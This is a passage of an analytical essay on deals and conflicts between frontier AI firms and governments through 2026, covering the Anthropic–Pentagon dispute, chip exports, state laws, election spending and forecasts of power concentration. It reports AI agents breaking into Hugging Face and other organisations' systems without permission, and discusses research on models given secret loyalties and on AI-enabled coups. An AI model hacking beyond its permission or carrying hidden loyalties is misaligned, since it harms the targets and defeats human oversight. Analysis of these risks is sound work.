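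Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. On the majority's reading, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. National Law Review adds that the definition could cover a software company that sends updates or cuts off customers who do not pay. This is the more worrying result for other firms because it gives officials a threat to use in almost any negotiation over software.

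On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are limited evidence without a count of the rulings that the court left in place. The request still seemed to be pending in early December. Until the court decides otherwise, the ban applies to the Defense Department and its contractors, but not to the rest of the government.

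Other officials kept dealing with Anthropic throughout the dispute. In June the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing the risk that they could bypass their security restrictions. The two sides agreed on safeguards, and the government lifted the controls within weeks, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The military itself reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

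The blacklisting did not deter investors either. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Its military contract was worth at most about 0.25 per cent of that amount. Yahoo, by contrast, had faced daily fines in 2008 that could have exceeded its entire value. Anthropic could afford to keep its two restrictions, but a smaller company with the same principles might not have survived losing its defence customers.

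### The agents escape, and the White House asks for promises

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In September OpenAI said its agents had also probed American government websites.

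The incidents weakened the companies' best argument for light regulation, that they understood their systems better than any official. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. That same day, Trump invited the companies to the White House and had them sign a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In 1927, by contrast, Congress had responded to seven months of radio interference with a licensing law.

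The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they agreed to:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
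2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It gives nobody outside the companies the power to punish a firm that hires a lenient auditor. But it goes further than the 2023 commitments by making a board committee responsible, so directors would find it harder to claim they had not known about a problem.

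The participants already disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord's text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

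Other parts of the government were less friendly. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The choice suggests he sees AI at least partly as a security matter.

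### What the states require

State laws, unlike the accord, are binding. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but in September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used, and puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise concerns. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

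New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. Since January 2026 employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and a 2025 law bans companies from offering therapy by AI alone.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta preferred a single federal standard. The companies that asked for pre-emption in 2025 wanted the federal government to override state laws before it had passed a comparable law of its own, though a company that operates nationwide can reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules.

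### AI money in the 2026 elections

The dispute over pre-emption moved into the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network that supports light national rules, started in August 2025 with money from Brockman, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One backed Democrats and another backed Republicans. A related non-profit could pay for advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

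Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, which supports stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First's fundraising arm. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which counted the results when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

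| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

The success rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The race in which the two groups clashed most directly is more informative. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June and lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and many reports credited it with his defeat, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him.

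After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. The Intercept calculated that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. By then, many voters had turned against the industry. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Committees linked to Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*).

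Democrats won control of the House. Wiener won a seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and HR NEWS cites polls in which voters did not rank AI among their main concerns, so it would be wrong to attribute the Democrats' victory to AI. Brockman had already withdrawn a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

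Some winning candidates may not do what their donors wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Standard Oil had the same problem after it gave money to Theodore Roosevelt's campaign. The donations may still help the donors, because stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, and 41 senators can block most bills.

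### What each side supplies

The exchanges since 2023 fall into five areas.

| Area | Government supplies | Firms supply | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Contracts and access to classified networks | Models and specialists | Who decides how the military may use a model |
| Chips | Export licences and money for factories | A share of revenue, or shares in the company | Whether sales to China help a rival too much |
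| Safety | Light federal rules and information about threats | Tests, audits and reports of incidents | Whether firms can check themselves |
| Data centres | Permits and help with electricity | Private investment | Local people bear costs such as higher electricity bills |
| Elections | Access and attempts to override state laws | Campaign money | Most voters are wary of AI |

The firms disagree about export controls and regulation. Nvidia wants to sell as many chips as possible, while Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic funds campaigns for regulation, and OpenAI's president funds campaigns against it. The two companies also compete for the same government customers, so a dispute between one of them and the Defense Department can benefit the other.

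The government is just as divided. The Defense Department called Anthropic a danger while other officials were negotiating over Mythos. The White House tried to override state AI laws, and almost every senator voted against doing so in 2025. Two courts considered much the same events and disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. A firm that loses with one agency can therefore often try another, which Alibaba could not do in 2020.

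Customers and citizens had little part in these bargains. Nobody represented foreign users of American models, even though Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. People living near data centres had to rely on local votes.

### The Gulf states and Europe

The rulers of the Gulf states supply capital and electricity. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, was one of Stargate's original funders. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and its partners agreed to build part of it. Days earlier the Trump administration had said it would cancel a Biden rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips the Emirates could buy. The Emirates in turn promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own.

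These projects need three parties because the American government can still stop them by refusing to license the chips. The Gulf rulers do not need voters' approval, which makes them attractive partners for companies that want to build quickly. In a leaked memo from July 2025, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment because it was hard to stay at the frontier without it, even though taking the money would probably enrich dictators.

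European governments regulate AI firms while also promoting Mistral, a French developer. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules on general-purpose models out of the European Union's AI Act. Mistral had lobbied against such rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The rules became law anyway and have applied since August 2025, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

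France nevertheless kept supporting Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download its chatbot, and the armed forces ministry signed an agreement to use its models. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder. A domestic developer gives European governments an alternative if an American company, or the American government, cuts them off. It can improve Europe's bargaining position even if its models are worse than Claude or ChatGPT, provided they are good enough that ministers would use them.

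### An alliance, or lobbying and procurement?

A coalition, in the sense used since the Cunard agreement, needs a lasting exchange and partners that change their behaviour to preserve it. Much of the American record does not meet this definition. The four defence awards were ordinary contracts, and the department replaced one supplier over terms it did not like. Companies in every industry ask for lighter rules and give money to candidates, so these actions alone do not show a coalition. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby harder against limits on AI as they grow richer, and will use their own systems to persuade the public, but it does not assume that governments will give them anything in return.

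The AI Now Institute (2025) sees a closer relationship, arguing that companies with enormous costs use government subsidies and military contracts to reduce their risk, and that talk of a race with China helps them avoid scrutiny. The claim about the race has held up well, since OpenAI and Google cited competition with China when they asked for relief from state laws. Military contracts look less important now than they did in 2025. A company that can raise $81.3 billion from investors does not depend on a contract worth at most $200 million. It has much more to gain from export policy, permits and the absence of strict rules.

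*The End of the Foundation Model Era* interprets the Anthropic case as the government choosing which companies may build the systems it will depend on. The designation fits that interpretation, but the rest of 2026 does not fit it well. Trump invited Amodei to sign the accord four days after the appeals court upheld the ban, and officials were still interested in Mythos. The government also has not tried to take over a developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers nationalisation very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the state's lack of expertise. It expects a partnership in which companies can still profit. It reasons that the government would want the companies' willing help, and Hegseth's failure to get that help through threats supports this.

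The best evidence for an alliance is that both sides changed their behaviour. OpenAI and Google dropped restrictions on military work. The Trump administration stopped blocking chip sales once Nvidia agreed to pay, and lifted its controls on Anthropic's models once the company agreed to safeguards. The summer's incidents gave the administration good reason to regulate, but it accepted promises instead. Each change also has an ordinary explanation. For example, Google may have just wanted the business, and Trump opposed regulation before any AI company gave him a reason to.

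The US government's arrangement with Nvidia and its stake in Intel come closest to coalitions, because each side got something specific from the other and has a reason to continue. Neither company mainly develops frontier models. The administration has a looser understanding with the companies that do, in which they invest and cooperate on security while it keeps federal rules light. This understanding goes beyond lobbying, but it has lasted less than two years under one president, and no company has yet had to keep its side when doing so was expensive.

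Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rival governments may believe American firms have close ties to the state even where few exist. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, although DeepMind was a private company based in London.

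## A forecast from earlier technologies, checked against AI

In July 2019, Leung submitted an Oxford doctoral thesis that tried to predict how frontier AI firms and governments would deal with each other, when few of those dealings had taken place. She looked for a common pattern in the politics of three earlier technologies in the United States and based her forecast on it. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check most of her predictions.

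### Who holds what, and when

The forecast concerns what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, could create vast economic value and could substantially affect national security. Three actors cooperate and compete over them. Leung defines these as the state, meaning the national government; firms; and researchers, meaning people at universities and non-profit institutions. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from accidents and misuse. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. These goals stay the same as a technology matures, but each actor's resources and constraints change.

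| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Provides a shrinking share | Provide a growing share | Always depend on someone else's |
| Ability to innovate | Declines | Grows | Matters less |
| Legislation | Makes the laws, and becomes readier to use them | Face tighter limits | Face tighter limits |
| Public concern | Faces growing pressure | Face growing pressure | Can use it to gain influence |

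The changes happen over three phases. During emergence, scientific breakthroughs attract public money, because the results are still too uncertain for private investors. During commercialisation, firms turn the research into products, private money replaces public money, and other countries begin to catch up. During consolidation and contestation, a few firms come to dominate the market and their conflicts with the state grow. This last phase typically begins with a shock, such as an accident or an attack, that frightens the public and gives the government a reason to regulate.

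Leung then examines each pair of actors. Two actors have a synergy when their goals align and one can supply what the other lacks, as when an army needs software that a firm wants to sell. They have a conflict when their goals clash and at least one can obstruct the other, as when a firm wants to export a product and the government can refuse a licence. The same two actors can have a synergy and a conflict at once. A synergy gives them a reason to form a coalition, but they may instead make a single sale.

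### Satellites and vaccines

The three technologies were aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, including the encryption dispute of the 1990s.

Aerospace began as a military project, and the government paid for much of its early research. After the Cold War, private investment gradually made up for cuts in public funding. Commercial satellites came to supply about 80 per cent of the American military's capacity for communications and image transmission. The satellite makers depended on the government too, because the Defense Department was their largest customer. When the government tightened controls on satellite exports, two of the leading companies, Loral and Hughes, quietly complied.

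Biotechnology grew out of publicly funded university research. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and private investment soon far exceeded public funding. Security became a central concern only after the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. The government then restricted dangerous materials and foreign researchers' access to them, and paid more firms to develop vaccines and treatments. Between 1995 and 2005 private firms won 307 federal biodefence grants and contracts, worth $137.1 million in total.

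Many biotechnology companies avoided this work because they could earn more elsewhere than from the government. In 2002 successful companies in the industry earned an average return of 28 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for major defence contractors.

Leung expected seven trends in the relationships between the actors. The table shows which of them she found in each case.

| Expected trend | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
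|---|---|---|---|
| State depends more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State's support matters less to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms' support matters more to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State tries harder to stop firms spreading technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State tries harder to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firms face more public anger for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
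| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Sixteen of the forecast's 21 entries match what has happened with AI. The model does well on who supports whom and on the state's attempts to control technology, but badly on public or researcher resistance to what firms do, where only two of six entries match.

In the thesis's sixth chapter, Leung explains the departures by three conditions that the model had left out:

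- **Origins.** The state put security first from the start in aerospace and cryptography, which had military beginnings. In biotechnology it began with economic growth.
- **The state as a customer.** Aerospace firms could rarely survive without government contracts, so the state could regulate them heavily and they seldom objected.
- **Visibility.** Companies such as Apple and Google, which sell to the public, responded to criticism. Less familiar suppliers could work for the state without much protest.

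The second condition has since become less reliable. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, describes the American space programme as dominated by Elon Musk. His company SpaceX still relies on government contracts, but the government has less power as a large customer because it also relies on SpaceX's rockets and cannot easily replace the company.

### Five predictions, seven years later

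In the thesis's abstract, Leung predicted tighter legislation and more pressure to serve national defence. The final chapters develop three more predictions, about export controls, firms' willingness to work with the state, and researchers.

| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state will use export controls on AI | Borne out |
| Legislation will increasingly constrain AI firms | Partly borne out |
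| Firms will face more pressure to serve defence | Borne out |
| Some firms will work with the state and others will refuse | Partly borne out |
| Researchers will lose influence | Partly borne out |

**Export controls.** The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it briefly applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Leung's prediction of such controls was fairly safe, since the Commerce Department had already published a list in November 2018 of eleven kinds of AI technology it might control, from computer vision to chips. Leung was right that firms would resist, as Nvidia did, but did not foresee that the government would permit sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

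She also expected the controls to have limited effect, especially on software, because the controls on encryption had failed. Chips turned out to be easier to control, but she had rated microprocessors low for security relevance in her classification and left them out of her case studies.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give a better account of why chips matter. They argue that a technology's strategic level is the product of three factors: its importance, the size of the costs or benefits that individual firms or military services ignore, and how far those effects favour one country over its rivals. A technology that scores zero on any of them is therefore not strategic. Medical research, for example, is important and greatly benefits people who did not pay for it, but rival countries soon share those benefits.

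The ignored costs and benefits can arise in three ways. Some products, such as aircraft engines, are so hard to start making that firms invest too little. Others, such as nineteenth-century railways, bring more benefit to the whole economy than to their owners. A few suppliers may also control something that has no good substitute, as when a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates for explosives in the First World War. Ding and Dafoe put integrated circuits since 1980 in this last group. Encryption never belonged in that group, because foreigners could write their own.

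California, New York and the European Union have passed binding laws on frontier developers. But Leung defined the state as the national government, and the federal trend is much less clear. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in 2025 and tried to override state laws.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of shock that should start the contestation phase. Public alarm and a voluntary accord followed, but no general federal law on frontier models. It may be too early to judge. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, Congress did not pass its main bioterrorism law until May 2002, and the Democrats who won the House in November 2026 had not yet taken their seats in December.

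**Pressure to serve defence.** The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic fits this forecast, but went further than Leung suggested. In her model, the state mostly pays for technology and uses the law to stop it spreading. In 2026 the department also threatened to use the law to compel Anthropic, one of its suppliers, and then blacklisted the company for insisting on two restrictions.

Leung expected some AI firms to sell to the military and others to refuse on ethical grounds. She thought the willing firms would mostly be less visible companies with a record of defence work. Evidence from 2018 and 2019 supported her forecast. Booz Allen Hamilton, a long-standing government contractor, won an $886 million contract for machine learning, and the start-up Anduril began working on Project Maven after Google withdrew.

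Firms did divide, but over how the military could use their models rather than whether to accept it as a customer. OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all offer chatbots to the public, took military contracts in 2025. Anthropic also took one, but objected to particular uses of its models. Consumer-facing companies may have become more willing to do defence work because the war in Ukraine and rivalry with China made it more respectable, or because training models had become so expensive that they wanted every large customer they could get.

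### Have researchers lost their influence?

The answer depends on who counts as a researcher. Leung defines researchers as academics and people at non-profit institutions, but most of her evidence on AI is about company employees.

Academics have lost ground in the way she expected. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which tracked dozens of significant machine-learning models and found that by 2022 industry had released all but three. A university cannot easily train a competing model, so a government that wants one has to deal with firms.

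The record of company employees is more mixed. In 2018 Google's staff opposed Project Maven and Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. By December the company had moved engineers off Dragonfly and the project had nearly stopped. Leung suggested that these successes might prove exceptional, because Amazon and Microsoft kept supplying government agencies that year despite similar protests. She was partly right. Google abandoned its promise on weapons in 2025, and OpenAI accepted all lawful military uses in 2026.

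In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a joint letter. Its effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, and the attack alone gave companies and politicians reason to act. The accord the companies signed in September gives employees no say over what their company builds. By December no change could be confidently traced to the letter, though a letter can also matter later, for instance by showing employees how many colleagues agree with them.

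OpenAI's employees had a clearer success when Greg Brockman withdrew a gift to Leading the Future after they protested. OpenAI lost no business when the gift was dropped, and Project Maven had also been a small contract for Google. Employees seem to win most easily when the company has little to lose, which is a weaker kind of influence than the 2018 protests suggested.

Leung also expected governments to restrict researchers' movements and publications in the name of security. The clearest recent examples come from China, where officials advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. American companies now publish less about their best models, but mostly by choice.

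On balance, academics have lost influence, and employees can no longer rely on being able to stop military work. But AI specialists remain scarce, and some of them run the companies. Dario Amodei was a researcher before he co-founded Anthropic, and the model treats his refusal of the Defense Department's terms as a firm's decision. If it were treated as a researcher's decision, the decline in influence would look much smaller.

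### Can three cases support a forecast?

None of the five predictions has failed outright, but Leung attached no dates or thresholds to them, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. The verdicts also depend on when they are made. The prediction about legislation looked like a clear success in late 2023, after Biden's executive order, and rather like a failure in early 2025.

The historical evidence is also weaker than three separate cases would suggest. Leung acknowledges that the case studies prompted some refinements to the model, so they do not test it independently. All three cases are American, and in each a new phase or round of contestation begins in 2001. The terrorist attacks that year changed American security policy in general, so tighter control of biotechnology and more surveillance of communications may reflect that one event rather than something that happens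 to every technology as it matures.

Leung also coded the cases alone, and some of her judgements are debatable. She counts biotechnology as a match for clashes between researchers and firms because many researchers objected to gene patents. Yet her chapter on biotechnology found little evidence of such conflict in practice, partly because most holders of DNA patents were universities or other non-profits. In aerospace, she found that the state had no conflict with researchers over spreading knowledge, but in 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on joint projects with China without special permission.

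People can draw different lessons from the same history. *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses a 2024 book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, which also compares AI with the Space Race. Harding emphasises how American presidents balanced defence with international cooperation, leading to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, while Leung emphasises military rivalry and the firms that served it. Both accounts are partly right, but they suggest different futures for AI. Having a second coder score the same history without seeing the first coder's results would show how much the scores depend on such choices of emphasis.

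The phases cannot be used to predict when anything will happen. Emergence lasts ten years for cryptography, 34 for aerospace and 56 for AI (1956 to 2012, by Leung's dating). Cryptography also fits the phases only if it has two separate periods of contestation. AI's current phase is difficult to identify. Its conflicts with the state belong to the last phase, but the use of frontier models is still spread across the equivalent of about nine equal suppliers, which is hardly consolidation.

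Even an accurate forecast of conflict would not show who wins. The government fought software firms over encryption and satellite makers over exports. Both count in the model as conflicts that grew, but the government lost the first and won the second. Nash's bargaining formula helps explain the difference, since satellite makers needed the government's business while software firms had customers all over the world.

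### A company with its own army

Leung accepted that AI could be an exception, for example if one company became so rich that it had unprecedented power. *Silicon Sovereigns* finds a precedent for such power in the East India Company, which, it says, controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. The trade figure is often repeated but almost certainly too high, because Britain probably had less than half of world trade at the time and the Company handled only part of Britain's.

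Its political power was real. Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765, after a series of military victories, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By 1803 it had around 200,000 soldiers. In return for its privileges, it paid customs duties and lent the government money, and in 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. The people of Bengal had no part in this exchange. When famine killed a large share of them in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting the land tax.

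The Company most resembles AI firms in how much more it knew than the government and how far it was from the people its decisions affected. Ministers in London depended on it for information about India, much as officials now depend on developers to explain their models. Like AI firms today, it also made decisions for millions of foreigners who could not vote for the government that was supposed to supervise it. *Silicon Sovereigns* argues that the divide between public and private power may matter more for AI than the rivalry between countries, and the Company's history shows how far the boundary between public and private power can shift.

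But the East India Company could tax people and use force against them, and an AI firm can do neither. Its users can switch to a competitor, and it needs electricity, chips and courts that governments control. Chesterman acknowledges that today's companies lack the Company's economic and military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. He also writes that company lawyers have hopelessly outmatched the government's in attempts to apply existing laws. Anthropic's mixed results in court in 2026 suggest a more even contest, though Anthropic brought those cases.

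Britain needed more than eighty years to take back the powers it had allowed the Company to acquire. In 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and took some control over how it governed. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion.

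They had two advantages that an American government lacks with AI firms. The Company needed public money at a critical moment, whereas Anthropic could turn to private investors during its dispute with the Defense Department. Parliament could also demand new terms whenever the Company's charter expired, usually after twenty years, while frontier AI firms need no such renewal.

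## Would advanced AI let a smaller coalition rule?

Several recent writers argue that advanced AI could let a coalition rule without depending on people outside it. The East India Company governed Bengal for almost a century without asking for the population's consent, but it needed Indian soldiers, and it lost its territories after many of them rebelled in 1857. Later coalitions also depended on outsiders, such as mill hands, taxpayers and conscripts. If the writers are right that AI could end this dependence, earlier technologies are a poor guide to how governments and AI firms will treat everyone else.

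### The argument step by step

1. Rulers and owners have needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices.
2. That need gave people bargaining power, because they could strike, evade taxes, mutiny or quietly ignore an order.
3. AI could eventually do most of this work.
4. A small alliance of officeholders and AI owners could then govern without everyone else's cooperation.

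The first step, that large undertakings have needed many people, is easy to accept. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Both figures come from *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours.

The second step is only partly true. Russia's serfs fed the country and had almost no say in how the tsars governed it. Being needed helps people only if enough of them can refuse together. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and failed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. People can also have political power without doing useful work for the state. Retired Americans do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians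 of both parties protect their pensions.

On the third step, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains why AI might differ from earlier machines. The industrial revolution automated certain manual tasks, and people moved into work that required more thought. If AI takes over the thinking too, they may have no other work to move into. Nobody knows when this might happen. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that such forecasts deserve little weight. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its current level.

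The fourth step does not follow from the other three. A country where nobody works could still hold elections, and its voters could tax the AI companies. Proponents of this argument therefore have to explain why elections would not be enough, and their explanations differ.

### How a few people might end up in control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity as a whole, including the people who seem to be in charge, could lose control without anyone planning it. In this account, companies replace workers because their competitors do. A state that no longer depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has less reason to serve them. AI also produces more of the culture that shapes what people want. People still vote and choose what to buy, but these choices have less and less influence.

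Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with a deliberate seizure of power in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three main dangers:

- A head of state could have military and government AI systems trained to obey him personally, even when he breaks the law.
- A company's leader could build a secret loyalty into its models. Each generation of models might then pass it on to the next, until the government was relying on systems that secretly served him.
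- A small group could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

For a coup of this kind, AI would only have to replace the people whose help a plotter needs, such as the special forces of 1991, and not the whole workforce. Even mass unemployment would not make a coup possible if human soldiers and officials could still refuse to take part.

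Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are more concerned with neglect. Laine argued in December 2024 that AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people, and Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, named the problem and compared it to life in oil states. In their longer joint work, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that governments build schools and companies pay good salaries largely because productive people earn them money. Once AI generates that money, this investment no longer brings a return. Some people still hold power in this account, at least for a while, but most others have nothing to offer them.

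In her later article, Hadshar thinks seizures of power, extreme wealth and public confusion could reinforce one another. In the interview, she imagines an America that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems help the parties choose candidates, who compete over the size of state handouts. Voters might be rich and content while a few people decided foreign policy and investment.

| Account | Main cause | Must someone plan it? | Who ends up in control? |
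|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition pushes firms and states to replace people | No | Possibly no human |
| AI-enabled coups | AI replaces the people a plotter would need | Yes | One leader or a small group |
| Intelligence curse | Investing in people stops paying | No | States and companies that earn money from AI |
| Extreme power concentration | Seizures of power, wealth and confusion reinforce one another | Not always | A few people, or a larger set of organisations |

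Carvalho's account comes closest to describing a coalition between government and business. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies lighter rules. The companies then take over much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and governments draw them into the security services because the technology is so dangerous. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. The American government's preference for light federal rules fits the first step. The later steps had not happened by the end of 2026, when the Defense Department was still fighting Anthropic in court.

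### Why the number of supporters matters

Selectorate theory explains why most people might do badly under a ruler who needs few supporters. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues distinguish the winning coalition, whose support the leader needs, from the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. A leader can reward the winning coalition privately or provide public goods, which benefit everyone.

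Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend. He can divide it among his supporters or spend it all on clean water, which is worth 3 to each inhabitant.

| Supporters he needs | Each receives if he pays them | Each gains from clean water | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3 | Payment |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | Clean water |

The ruler switches to clean water when he needs more than about 333 supporters. In a country of 100,000 people, the water would be worth 300,000 in total, but a ruler who needs only ten supporters still would not provide it.

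He also need not spend everything he has. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, explains that a leader pays his coalition just enough to stop its members from defecting to a rival. How much that is depends on how easily he or a rival could replace them. Suppose a rival offers each of the ten supporters 100 to change sides this year. Once in power, he may choose different supporters, so a defector has only a probability p of being paid in the ten years that follow. If the rival would later pay the same yearly amount z as the present ruler, and money keeps its value, a supporter stays loyal when

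11z ≥ 100 + 10pz, or z ≥ 100/(11 − 10p).

If only those ten people have a say in choosing the leader, any rival will need all of them, so p is 1. The ruler must pay each of them 100 and keeps nothing. If the rival can choose his ten from a selectorate of 10,000, p is 0.001, and the ruler pays about 9 each and keeps about 909. Similarly, in Peru, Montesinos paid much smaller bribes to politicians he could easily replace than to the owners of television channels.

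AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. It could also make the remaining supporters easier to replace, and a general who knows that software could do his job has little bargaining power.

The intelligence curse is a separate effect that works through the ruler's income and requires no change in who chooses him. Suppose schools cost 1,000 and later bring in 1,500 in taxes from better-educated workers. Even a ruler with ten supporters will build them, because he can then pay each supporter 150 instead of 100. If AI does the work instead, the schools bring in no extra taxes, and he has no selfish reason to build them.

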